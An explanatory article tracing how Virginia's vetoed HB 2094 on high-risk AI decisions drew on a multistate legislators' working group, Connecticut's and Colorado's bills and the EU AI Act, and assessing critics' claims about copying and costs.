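# The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group and Virginia's vetoed AI bill, HB 2094

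## The legislators' group and the bill design its members shared

House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was a Virginia bill on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat, filed it on 7 January 2025. The General Assembly passed it in February, with a Senate vote of 21 to 19, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March, according to the bill history in VPAP's *HB2094* (2025).

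On the day Maldonado filed HB 2094, the policy writer Dean Woodley Ball (2025) wrote in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* that similar bills in several states "seem to have emerged" from a working group of state legislators. He noted that the sponsors in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas all sat on its steering committee. Three days later Jules Polonetsky (2025), head of the think tank that hosted the group, wrote in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* that his organisation drafted no bills and did not push lawmakers toward any particular approach. Both accounts could be right, since the think tank ran the meetings and the legislators filed the bills.

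### How the group formed

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group began as conversations about privacy law. Robert Rodriguez, now the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored his state's consumer privacy act in 2021. In the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), he recalled that James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, then contacted him to ask how he had done it. Maroney's own privacy bill passed a year later, and legislators from other states joined the conversations. By Rodriguez's account, the discussion turned to AI in 2022. Members say their cooperation began that year.

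The working group began meeting on 14 September 2023, Pluribus News reported in *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states*, and more than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states took part that autumn. When the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) formally announced the group in October 2024, it put the membership at over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. Any state legislator, state official or current member of their staff could join, so the number is a weak measure of members' commitment.

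The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, hosted the group until February 2025. By its own figure, it gets over 90 percent of its funding from the private sector. Several legislators asked it to act as facilitator in 2023, Polonetsky writes, and it convened the meetings and helped find speakers. Maroney later described the role as "purely providing administrative support" in Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025). He had joined the leadership council of FPF's AI centre in June 2024, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Joins Leadership Council of Future of Privacy Forum* (2024).

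A steering committee chaired by Maroney set the topics and agenda. The Future of Privacy Forum's web page for the group, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, lists eleven members: seven Democratic legislators, three Republican legislators and an official from California's privacy agency. Maldonado represented Virginia and Rodriguez represented Colorado. Texas's member was Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican who had sponsored the state's privacy law.

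The group alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke, and closed sessions for legislators and their staff. Both ran under the Chatham House Rule, which usually lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they don't identify the speaker. FPF described a stricter version, in which participants did not share details of the conversation with anyone outside the session, including other FPF staff. Anyone tracing a clause from one state to another therefore has to rely on bill texts, dates and members' public statements.

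### How the high-risk framework works

*U.S. State AI Legislation*, by FPF staff members Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), surveys state bills from 2023 and 2024. The most common design it found puts duties on those who make and use AI for important decisions about people. This design is called the high-risk framework because the bills in Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia apply it to "high-risk" AI systems.

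Suppose a credit union buys a tool to score loan applicants and rejects those with low scores. The company that built the tool is the developer, a term that also covers a company that substantially modifies someone else's system. The credit union is the deployer, because it uses the system to make decisions about people.

Whether the law covers the tool depends on two definitions. A consequential decision, such as refusing a loan, is one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things such as education, work, housing, credit, insurance or health care, or on their cost. The AI output must also be a substantial factor in the decision, which legislators have found the hardest part to define. Under Colorado's 2024 law, an output is a substantial factor if it assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. If a loan officer reads the score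 next to an applicant's pay slips, the tool would meet that test, because the score could change the decision.

Other wordings would change which AI systems the law covers. If it covered only AI that was the "controlling factor", the credit union could reply that its loan officer controls the decision, even if the officer merely rubber-stamps the AI's output, as civil rights groups feared. Industry representatives objected that a law covering anything "facilitating" a decision might include calculators and spreadsheets. "Substantial factor" was meant as a middle ground, but Rice and colleagues report that neither camp supported it.

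Before the credit union gets the tool, the developer has to hand over documents about it. In Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), the text as Maldonado filed it, these cover:

- the tool's intended uses and known limitations;
- any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the developer did to reduce it;
- how the developer tested the tool and examined its data sources for bias;
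- how the deployer should use and monitor it.

The credit union must then use reasonable care to protect its applicants from algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. Maroney also used an example from lending in Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, citing a Lehigh University study in which Black mortgage applicants were refused more often than white applicants with identical finances.

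The framework attaches specific steps to "reasonable care", since the term alone doesn't tell a credit union what to do. The deployer must set up a risk management programme, with named staff and procedures, and complete an impact assessment, a written record of the system's purpose, data, outputs, discrimination risks and safeguards. Under HB 2094 as filed, the credit union would have to complete the assessment before first using the tool and again within 90 days of a significant update. Nobody outside the company has to approve the document. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared with Rodriguez on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast, said that someone had suggested making companies file every assessment with Colorado's attorney general. People doubted that the state had the server space or the staff to read them, so the attorney general was given the power to request them instead.

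The applicant learns that an automated system is in use, what it is for, and whom to contact. If the credit union refuses the loan, it gives the main reason and lets the applicant correct wrong data and appeal.

The state attorney general enforces Colorado's law. It has no private right of action, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it, though older civil rights laws still apply. A deployer that followed the statute's steps gets a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court assumes it used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. A 2024 California bill, AB 2930, would instead have barred the use of a tool once an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination. Rice and colleagues think a blanket ban is more likely to make companies liable even if they were careful. Industry preferred the duty of care for that reason, while consumer advocates worried that it departed from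 ordinary civil rights standards.

### From Connecticut to Colorado

Maroney put this design into Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 in early 2024. He had help from the interstate group, which Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) still called informal. Companies also supplied ideas. An executive of Workday, which sells human resources software, presented to the group on 1 March 2024. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found that key language in the Connecticut bill matched Workday's own model bill almost word for word. Maroney told The Record he had considered the company's ideas. Workday favoured the "controlling factor" test, but the term "substantial factor" lasted. Rice and colleagues trace it to SB 2 and from there to Colorado's law.

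SB 2 passed the Connecticut Senate and died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened to veto it. Lamont preferred federal rules. He said in Government Technology's *Conn. Lawmaker Leads Large-Scale Talks on AI Regulations* that if states had to act, they should move "as a collective" rather than have one state do it alone.

That May, Colorado enacted Rodriguez's SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, which was the first state law built on the high-risk framework. Pluribus News and MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* both describe Maroney's failed bill, SB 2, as its model. Rodriguez says the Colorado bill "was started through the multi-state" and took some of its definitions from the European Union's AI Act. These accounts are broadly consistent, since SB 2 had come out of the same group. Maroney later said his 2025 bill would include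 some Colorado provisions, according to Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025*. The Colorado law is unsettled, and a state working group has since drafted a replacement, according to Law Week Colorado's *New draft poised to replace Colorado AI Act*.

### Model bills and the hearing of January 2025

Members and their host, FPF, described the group's purpose somewhat differently. Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023) reported that in October 2023 members were meeting every two weeks to produce a bill template that all states could start from, and that Maroney hoped for "some good model legislation that people will take". A year later, FPF wrote on the group's page that it "does not aim to advance specific policies, frameworks, or proposals", though individual members, including those on the steering committee, might file bills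 or release model legislation on their own initiative. That same autumn, Maroney told Communications Daily that the goal was a basic framework that legislators could replicate across state lines.

The group then published an open letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024), on 12 December 2024 on the website of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Sixty-two lawmakers from 32 states signed it, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senators Looney, Duff & Maroney Sign onto Multi-State-Authored Artificial Intelligence Op-Ed* (2024). The signatories, who included Maldonado and four other Virginia legislators, promised "draft models of legislation by the beginning of January" but said that a model by particular members did not imply endorsement by the rest. Later that month, Maroney said in Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill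 a 2025 priority* that the working group itself would unveil a model bill early in January.

Maldonado seems to have seen it much as Maroney did. In a Pluribus News *Q&A* about HB 2094, she said she expected a number of states to bring similar discrimination bills in 2025, and that the next step was to look at "other issues where we might want to create model legislation". The word "other" suggests she already counted the discrimination bill as a model. In its disclaimers, FPF denies only that the group or its host endorsed any text, which is consistent with two steering committee members writing one and the group holding a hearing on it.

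That hearing took place online on 27 January 2025, two weeks later than Maroney had first planned. The programme, Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025), lists a "High-Risk AI" framework based on legislation that Maroney and Rodriguez had drafted, and Capriglione's Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. Speakers also addressed a Connecticut variant of the framework. Each speaker had five minutes, followed by up to ten minutes of questions from legislators.

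Eight of the fifteen speakers on the programme came from technology companies or their trade associations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Workday. Five came from labour, consumer and digital rights groups, and the other two from the Abundance Institute and Duke University. A speaker for one of the consumer groups complained afterwards, in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025), that the "vast majority" of those invited represented industry, though the programme shows only a slim majority.

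In *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, Abbate (2025) spoke for SIIA, the software industry's trade association. She called the model "a thoughtful approach" and asked for narrower definitions. She wanted "algorithmic discrimination" to cover only measurable, demonstrable harm, and she thought the education provisions might discourage schools from using helpful software. She argued that only deployers should have to inform consumers, because developers often can't see how customers use their products. She objected to the Connecticut version's requirement that developers disclose technical documents to third parties and the attorney general, and asked Maroney to drop its labelling requirement for AI-generated content.

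Consumer advocates, by contrast, wanted a stricter bill. In *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025), Consumer Federation of America warned against broad exemptions and defences for companies, and asked for funding for enforcement and a private right of action. The privacy group EPIC (2025) also wanted individuals to be able to sue, and urged legislators to prohibit algorithmic discrimination outright, which would have meant dropping the duty of care at the centre of the draft.

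None of this advice could have shaped HB 2094 as introduced, because Maldonado had filed it twenty days earlier. On the day of the hearing, a Virginia House committee voted 12 to 10 to advance a rewritten version. The model draft was released between late December and 27 January, so it may have come out anywhere from a few days before her filing to nearly three weeks after it. In late December, Maroney was still promising the draft for early January, and the text of his Connecticut bill was not yet public. By mid-January, MultiState listed HB 2094 among eleven bills of this type in seven states, while Connecticut's 2025 bill was still a placeholder.

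The public dates don't rule out private sharing. Maldonado sat on the steering committee with both people who wrote the draft, and the group held closed sessions so that legislators could talk candidly about their approaches. She could also build on her own bill, HB 747, which she had filed in January 2024, before Maroney unveiled that year's SB 2.

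## What HB 2094 took from the shared framework and what it changed

Maldonado filed HB 747 on 9 January 2024, before Connecticut's SB 2 or Colorado's law was public, so she can't have copied either published text. HB 747 still had much of the high-risk framework. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (Virginia General Assembly, 2024), required deployers to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and notify the people affected. Developers had to document their systems' limits and risks, but they owed no general duty of care. The bill also put separate duties on developers of generative AI.

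MultiState's *State AI Legislation in 2024 Targets High-Risk Systems and Algorithmic Bias* (2024) grouped HB 747 with bills in New York, Vermont and Oklahoma that drew on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a list of five principles for AI systems. It linked HB 747 to the principles on safe systems, protection from discrimination, and notice. At the time, MultiState was still waiting for Connecticut's framework.

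A year later, Pluribus News called Maldonado one of the first lawmakers to file this type of bill and wrote that the bill had "since become a model for other states". The dates support the claim that Maldonado was among the first, but the bill's influence is harder to judge because Pluribus News elsewhere named Maroney's bill as the model for Colorado's.

HB 747 and Maroney's bill do share some wording, however. Both define artificial intelligence, in nearly the same sentence, by tasks "normally associated with human intelligence or perception". Under HB 747, a deployer that used data to "retrain" a system had to describe the data it used to "retrain" it. The matching clause in Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins with data used to "customize" the system but ends with data used to "retrain" it. This mismatch is more revealing than the shared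 definition, because Connecticut's drafters seem to have started from a text with "retrain" in both places and changed only the first.

That text may have been HB 747, which would partly support Pluribus News's account. It may also have been an older draft that both sponsors had seen, since the working group had been meeting since September 2023. Another possible source is Workday's model bill, which The Record matched to Connecticut's bill.

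### From HB 747 to the final text

On 5 February 2024 a House committee proposed a shorter version, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-risk Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024). The committee removed the generative AI duties. It also deleted "use reasonable care" from the deployer's main duty, which on its face made that duty stricter, since deployers would have to avoid any foreseeable risk of discrimination. The committee added a definition of "consumer" that excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". Virginia's consumer privacy law uses the same wording, but it fits awkwardly in a bill about hiring.

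Legislators carried HB 747 over to 2025, and in the meantime Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative study body, took it up. According to the commission's *Meeting Summary* (2024), its AI subcommittee, which included Maldonado, met on 3 September 2024. Gates Palissery, a doctoral student working in a senator's office, presented what a comprehensive AI law might contain, drawing on bills from Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and Maryland. Maldonado said she wanted to adjust her bill's definitions. The chair asked staff to draft language merging HB 747 with a bill on AI in government, but the commission eventually listed the two separately. It recommended HB 747 only "in concept", a label for drafts that were still changing.

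The bill that Maldonado filed on 7 January 2025 was much closer to Colorado's law. The Virginia General Assembly's print of HB 2094 lists 18 excluded technologies, from anti-fraud software to spreadsheets and chatbots, in the same order as Colorado's law. The chatbot entry in both texts refers to an "accepted use policy". The usual term is "acceptable use policy", which HB 2094 uses in another section, so the drafters almost certainly copied the entry from Colorado's law.

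In another slip that resembles the wording of Connecticut's bill, HB 2094 as filed referred to enforcement actions "brought on or after such date" without having given a date. The matching sentence in Connecticut's bill uses "said date" to refer back to 1 July 2025, while Colorado's repeats its date in full.

Maldonado's new bill also contained provisions that neither state's text had. It replaced HB 747's "controlling factor" with "substantial factor", but defined a substantial factor as the "principal basis" for a decision. It created two new roles, the integrator and the distributor. An integrator, which builds someone else's AI system into a software product, would have had to adopt a use policy and pass information to deployers. A distributor, which makes a system available on the market, would have had to withdraw any system it had reason to think broke the law.

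The House committee's rewrite of 27 January, Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), made the bill tougher in some places and weaker in others. Among the tougher changes:

- Developers now owed a duty of care, with a rebuttable presumption.
- Deployers got their own presumption only if the developer had also paid for an audit by an independent firm on the attorney general's list.
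- Deployers had to publish a description of the system's logic and the results of their latest impact assessment.

The committee also removed distributors from the bill. It limited consequential decisions to the "provision or denial" of a service, while the filed bill had also covered "cost or terms". The amended bill would probably not have covered a lender that used AI to charge some borrowers more but did not deny them loans.

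Banks and credit unions gained the most. The filed bill exempted them only if their regulators' rules on AI were at least as strict as the bill and required regular audits for discrimination. The committee cut those conditions, so any published guidance on high-risk AI would be enough. The edit left a sentence that breaks off after "and such guidance or regulations", and the legislature never fixed it.

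The House passed this version on 4 February, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025). A substitute in the Senate's General Laws and Technology Committee, dated 12 February, then removed most of the House's additions. The Virginia General Assembly's print of that draft has no integrator, no audits and no public page for impact assessments. It limits the developer's duty to risks from "intended and contracted uses", a phrase from Colorado's law. The Senate passed the bill on 19 February, and the final text closely follows the 12 February draft.

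### Where the final provisions came from

The table groups the main provisions of the final bill by where they appear to come from, based on wording and dates. "Connecticut" means the February 2024 committee text of SB 2, and "Colorado" means the law as enacted in 2024.

| Apparent origin | Final HB 2094 | The other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over from HB 747 | Covers systems "specifically intended" for consequential decisions | Connecticut and Colorado cover systems by their role "when deployed" |
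| | Four exemptions for minor tasks | HB 747 has all four, Colorado has two, and Connecticut's definition has none |
| | Penalties up to $1,000, or $1,000 to $10,000 for wilful violations | HB 747 has the same amounts; Colorado treats violations as unfair trade practices |
| Adopted from Connecticut and Colorado | List of 13 protected groups | Both list 12 of them, without sexual orientation; HB 747 has no list |
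| | Developer's duty of care with a rebuttable presumption | Both have it; HB 747 and HB 2094 as filed do not |
| | 19 excluded technologies | Colorado lists 18 of them; HB 747 and Connecticut's definitions have no such list |
| New or narrower in Virginia | "Principal basis" test | Colorado has "assists in making"; HB 747 and Connecticut have "controlling factor" |
| | Consumers exclude people acting in an employment context | HB 747's February 2024 substitute has the same exclusion; Connecticut and Colorado count any resident |
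| | No government services | HB 747 also leaves them out; Connecticut and Colorado include them |
| | Only deployers publish a statement on managing risk | Connecticut and Colorado also require one from developers, and reports of discrimination to the attorney general |
| | No integrator role | HB 2094 had one as filed and in the House substitute; Connecticut and Colorado have none |

HB 2094 took the list of excluded technologies from the Colorado family of bills but left out its main limit. In Colorado, a listed technology loses its exemption if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. A chatbot that questioned prospective tenants and recommended some of them to a landlord might therefore have been exempt under HB 2094, as long as it had an acceptable use policy.

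HB 2094 also broadened one of the four minor-task exemptions, which covers tools that detect patterns in past decisions. It dropped the condition, found in both HB 747 and Colorado's law, that the tool not be meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review.

Virginia's bill was stricter than Colorado's law in some respects, though. Colorado exempts deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk management programme and the impact assessment if they meet certain conditions, but Virginia had no such exemption for small businesses. Virginia's bill also listed parole, probation and pardons among its consequential decisions, which Colorado's law does not. That addition might have had little effect, because the bill's definition of a "person" excludes governments, so a state parole board would not count as a deployer.

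### One hiring tool under two texts

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank 200 job applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The recruiter chooses whom to hire, but the other 180 applicants lose their chance because of the ranking.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the ranking is clearly a substantial factor because it "assists in making" the decision and could alter its outcome. Colorado's definition depends on what the system does in use, so it doesn't matter whether the vendor meant the tool to be decisive.

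Under HB 2094, the ranking would have to be the principal basis for the decision. The bill defined this as using an AI output to decide without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or without "meaningful consideration by a human". Nobody read the 180 applications, so if each rejection is a separate decision, the ranking was its principal basis and the bill would apply. The wording favours treating each rejection separately, since it refers to a decision "concerning the consumer", meaning one particular person.

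The employer could still argue that there was only one decision, whom to hire, and that the recruiter made it. It could also call the ranking a "preparatory task", which is one of the four exemptions and is not defined in the bill. Or, if the vendor sold the tool as an aid to recruiters, the employer could argue that nobody "specifically intended" the tool to decide anything. The bill doesn't specify whose intention counts.

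Now suppose the recruiter reviews all 200 applications, with the ranking beside them. Colorado's law still applies, because the ranking helps with the decision and could change it. The law would stop applying only if the ranking played no part, for example because the recruiter never saw it. HB 2094 would probably not have covered the tool if the recruiter gave each application real thought, even if the ranking influenced many of her choices.

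The bill is less clear about a recruiter who spends five seconds on each application and follows the tool's ranking. If the principal basis test requires both human involvement and meaningful consideration to be missing, her five seconds take the tool outside the law. If only one has to be missing, the tool is covered, because she gave no applicant meaningful consideration. The second reading fits the text better. There can't be meaningful consideration without human involvement, so the first reading would make the words "meaningful consideration" redundant. The final bill also would have required courts to read consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly.

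Other drafting problems would have made the bill harder for a court to apply. HB 2094 as filed described a substantial factor as one that "is" the principal basis for a decision. In the Senate draft and the final text, it is a factor that "uses the principal basis", which makes little sense. The definitions are also circular. Whether a system is high-risk depends on whether it is a substantial factor, which depends on the principal basis test, which applies only to the output of a high-risk system.

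It is unclear whether HB 2094 protected job applicants at all. The bill covered decisions about a consumer's "access to employment", but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an employment context. If applying for a job counted as acting in that context, the bill's reference to employment would have had almost no effect. A court would probably have avoided that result by limiting the exclusion to people acting as employees, such as a manager buying software for her company. The question doesn't arise under Colorado's law, which protects any resident.

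Even if the bill did cover the tool, it would have given a rejected applicant less than Colorado's law does. Colorado's law gives her notice before the decision, reasons for a rejection, and a chance to correct data and appeal. HB 2094 required notice when a deployer used a system "to interact with a consumer", which a ranking tool running in the background may never do. The final text also limited explanations, corrections and appeals to decisions based on personal data beyond what the person had given the deployer directly. If the tool ranked her only on the CV she sent in, she would have had no right to any of the three.

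### What matching wording can prove

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* described HB 2094 as "closely modeled" on Colorado's act. The wording supports a close relationship. Both texts list the same 18 technologies in the same order, with the same odd phrase about an "accepted use policy". Two drafters working separately would not have produced that match, so either one copied the other or both used a third text.

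The wording can't show how the text reached Virginia, since a clause would look the same whichever way it came. Rodriguez or Maroney could have given Maldonado drafts privately through the working group, but anyone in Richmond could also have copied Colorado's law, which had been public since May 2024. Virginia's legislators had also discussed Colorado's and Connecticut's bills at their own commission's meeting in September.

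Colorado's law may not have been the only source. The House substitute of January 2025 required deployers to tell consumers about "any human components" of a system and how its automated parts inform decisions. Colorado's law has no such requirement, but Connecticut's February 2024 bill has one in almost the same words. The working group's model draft, which Maroney helped write, is another possible source.

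Some of the shared language may come from Europe. The four minor-task exemptions closely resemble a list in Article 6 of the European Union's AI Act, which also has a distributor role. According to Rodriguez, Colorado borrowed from the Act too, but Virginia can't have taken all four exemptions from Colorado's law, which has only two of them. HB 747 also had all four months before Colorado acted. Maldonado's drafters may have used the European text directly or worked from someone else's draft that did.

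The differences are just as hard to trace. The principal basis test does not appear in Connecticut's February 2024 bill, Colorado's law or HB 747, so it looks like Virginia's own. It was already in HB 2094 when Maldonado filed the bill. Pluribus News reported that she had spent months before then refining the bill with industry, civil society and labour groups. Any of these groups could have proposed the test, or she could have found it in another state's draft.

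## The charge that Virginia was copying Colorado, and the replies

The bill's main opponents usually objected to a European model, and they didn't use the word "copy". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that promotes free markets and limited government, told a House subcommittee on 27 January that the bill was "essentially modelled after E.U. AI policy" (Thierer 2025, *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*). NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, urged Youngkin to reject "a restrictive regulatory model found in the European Union".

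Supporters were more direct about the bill's link to Colorado's law. In *Victory in Virginia* (2025), the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that had testified for the bill, celebrated its passage and described it as "modeled after the Colorado AI Act". It also quoted Tatiana Rice of FPF, who found Virginia's framework "notably narrower in scope".

Opponents mostly cited Colorado as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, urged Youngkin in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) to avoid "Colorado's missteps".

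### Ball's argument

On 13 February 2025, six days before the Virginia Senate passed the bill, Dean Ball argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that about ten states were considering laws "substantially similar" to Colorado's. He added that members of the working group's steering committee had sponsored many of them. The bills also shared mechanisms and wording with the EU's AI Act. He concluded that FPF had probably been more than a neutral host of the group.

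Ball's count of states is about right. He listed ten, including Virginia, though California and Iowa had no bill number yet. By late March, MultiState had found algorithmic discrimination bills in 16 states besides Virginia, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). It is harder to judge how similar the bills were, and Ball wrote that they "vary considerably between states". He also opened by saying that more than a dozen states were "implementing" such laws, when only Colorado had passed one.

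Ball overstated the steering committee's role when he wrote that "nearly every" legislator on it had introduced a bill of this type. Four of its ten legislators came from Alaska, Florida and Minnesota, which are on neither his list nor MultiState's. Unless those four had filed bills in earlier years, at most six of the ten had introduced one. Five states on his list (Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska, New Mexico and Oklahoma) had nobody on the committee, although their sponsors may have belonged to the wider group. Legislators who already wanted to regulate AI were the most likely to join, so some members would probably have filed bills without the group.

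Virginia's bill does overlap with the EU's AI Act. Ball compared their four exemptions for minor tasks, which are nearly identical, and their impact assessments, which are less alike. Both assessments cover purpose, risks and oversight, but only the AI Act's requires deployers to say how often they will use the system and which groups it will affect, and only Virginia's requires them to say what data goes into it.

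Laura Caroli examined the comparison at greater length in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, written for CSIS, a Washington think tank. She found another match in the rules on labelling AI-generated content, where Virginia's drafters "clearly appear to have cribbed" from the AI Act. But she also found that similar wording does not always mean Virginia copied the Act. Both texts define an "AI system" in similar terms because both took the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

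Caroli concluded that the bill was not a Virginian version of the AI Act, because the duties were so different. The AI Act regulates each high-risk system as a product, so every such system must meet technical requirements on matters such as logging, accuracy and cybersecurity. The company responsible for the systems has ten further obligations of its own. By her count, Virginia's developers would have had two obligations in all. European fines for breaking the high-risk rules run up to €15 million, against Virginia's maximum of $10,000 per violation. So Ball was right that parts of the text came from Europe, but he went too far in calling it "a fact" that the bills imported "major parts" of the AI Act, at least in Virginia's case.

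The European wording also does little to show that Virginia copied Colorado, whose law has only two of the four exemptions.

### FPF's reply and withdrawal

Ball based his case against FPF on the sponsors' committee seats, the language the bills shared and the conduct of FPF's staff. He wrote that the staff had published broadly supportive op-eds and that legislators had thanked them in public. He conceded that nobody could say who "led" the creation of the bills, but found it hard to believe that FPF had been "an entirely neutral facilitator". Elsewhere in the essay, he much less cautiously described FPF as helping to export European technology regulation to American legislatures.

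Jules Polonetsky answered for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) on 25 February. He didn't name Ball, but wrote that "some critics opposed to state AI legislation" had made inaccurate claims. He wrote that FPF did not work to bring European-style regulation into US states, and he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not suit the country. He said FPF had played no role in Giovanni Capriglione's Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group.

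Texas mattered to the dispute because Ball thought its bill had borrowed the most from Europe, including parts of the AI Act's list of banned uses. Polonetsky's answer makes it less likely that FPF supplied that language, though it doesn't explain where Capriglione got it. Polonetsky gave no similar account of the Virginia bill. He had written in January that FPF drafted no bills, and nothing in Ball's essay contradicts that. FPF staff liked the bills and hosted their sponsors, so they were not neutral about the outcome, but that isn't evidence that they wrote any of the text.

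In the same statement, Polonetsky announced that FPF would withdraw its support for the working group. He feared that misperceptions about the group would damage FPF's wider reputation for non-partisanship. Virginia's legislature had already passed HB 2094, so the withdrawal could not have changed the text, but it left the group without its host while Youngkin was still deciding on the bill.

### Who could sue

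Ball was plainly wrong about who could sue in Virginia. He warned that many lawsuits were likely "especially in states like Virginia and New Mexico", where, he wrote, the bills let anyone sue. The version of HB 2094 that the Virginia General Assembly printed on 7 January gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce it and ruled out a private cause of action. The later text in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025) has the same two clauses. Three days after Ball's essay, consumer advocates were still asking senators to add a right to sue.

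The R Street Institute (2025) also warned Youngkin, in a letter on 20 February, that the bill failed "to clearly limit the potential for frivolous litigation". But the bill gave private parties no new way to sue, though people could still sue under older civil rights and consumer laws. Before suing, the attorney general had to consult the company on whether it could fix the violation, and could then give it 45 days to do so.

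R Street's letter claimed that HB 2094 built on the EU's "failed regulatory model" and cited Ball's essay in support. Thierer's January testimony had cited an earlier Ball article for a similar point. Several organisations made this argument to Youngkin, but at least part of it came from Ball.

### Whether Virginia would import an unsettled law

The more practical objection was that Colorado had not yet worked out how to apply its own law. Ball wrote that Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while complaining of its "complex compliance regime", and urged legislators to simplify it before it took effect in early 2026. Colorado set up a task force of legislators and others to recommend changes.

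The task force reported on 30 January 2025, three days after HB 2094 cleared its first House committee. By Ball's account, it found "apparent consensus" only on a few relatively minor changes. Members were in "firm disagreement" over the definition of "substantial factor" and hadn't settled what the duty of care should require of companies. Kovacevich added that Colorado's lawmakers were already considering whether to roll back some of the heavier provisions.

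This objection was stronger on the duty of care than on "substantial factor". Maldonado's bill used much the same duty as Colorado's law, with the same kind of rebuttable presumption, so it would have brought the dispute over that duty to Virginia. But the bill defined "substantial factor" much more narrowly, which would have avoided Colorado's dispute over the definition, although its own wording was muddled enough to cause a new one.

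Maldonado said she was open to further changes before the bill took effect in July 2026. Polis had also counted on later changes when he signed Colorado's law, and eight months later the hardest questions there were still unresolved. Renee Ding, who manages a fund for Democratic candidates, wrote in Cardinal News (2025) that Colorado had set "a strong precedent" for balancing progress with safety. That was premature, since no company had yet had to comply with Colorado's law.

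### What business groups asked for

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, told the House subcommittee in January that HB 2094 could add to "a growing patchwork" of state AI laws. Thierer made the same complaint. It is in tension with Ball's objection that the bills were too much alike, since a patchwork consists of laws that differ. Polonetsky defended the working group by arguing that shared bills would spare companies conflicting rules. HB 2094 would also have let a deployer reuse an impact assessment completed for another law, if the two assessments were reasonably similar.

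By the time the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Youngkin on 19 February, its main points were existing law and small business. It said legislators had not checked whether Virginia law already covered the harms in question, and that the bill didn't fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act. The letter did not mention Colorado. It correctly said that HB 2094, unlike Virginia's consumer privacy law, had no explicit relief for small businesses. The bill also differed in this from Colorado's law, which exempts some small deployers from the most expensive duties.

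The Chamber supported this point with a survey finding that 98 percent of small businesses use tools that are in some way AI-enabled. That figure is a poor guide to how many of them the bill would have affected, because HB 2094 excluded spell-checkers, spreadsheets, spam filters and many other common tools, and it applied only to consequential decisions.

Caroli had a better argument about smaller organisations. She noted that Virginia's bill put more of the burden on deployers than on developers, the reverse of the AI Act, and asked readers to imagine a public school working through a fifty-page technical standard. The bill excluded government bodies, so a public school is a poor example, but a small private college or landlord would have faced the same problem. The Transparency Coalition supported the bill but shared some of this concern.

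Both R Street and the Chamber wanted Virginia to rely on existing law and fill gaps as they appeared. Thierer pointed out that discrimination in employment and housing is illegal whether or not a company uses AI. Maldonado's bill was consistent with this, since it defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" treatment or impact, but it added a duty to look for discrimination beforehand. That duty matters most when victims can't see the discrimination themselves. For example, an applicant rejected by a ranking tool may never learn enough to bring a claim under the older laws.

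Thierer also described a "highly politicized permitting process" in which companies would wait for officials to interpret the bill's terms before innovating. HB 2094 did not require permits. He cited a smaller cost from the state's fiscal analysis, which estimated that enforcement would require two lawyers and an investigator at $425,475 a year.

### The $290 million estimate

Kovacevich put the possible cost of compliance for everyone with a stake in AI in Virginia at "a staggering $290 million", with further costs each time a model was updated. He credited an analysis by his organisation, Chamber of Progress. CIO Dive, a trade news site, dated the analysis to February. Neither account explains how the group reached the figure or whether it was a yearly cost.

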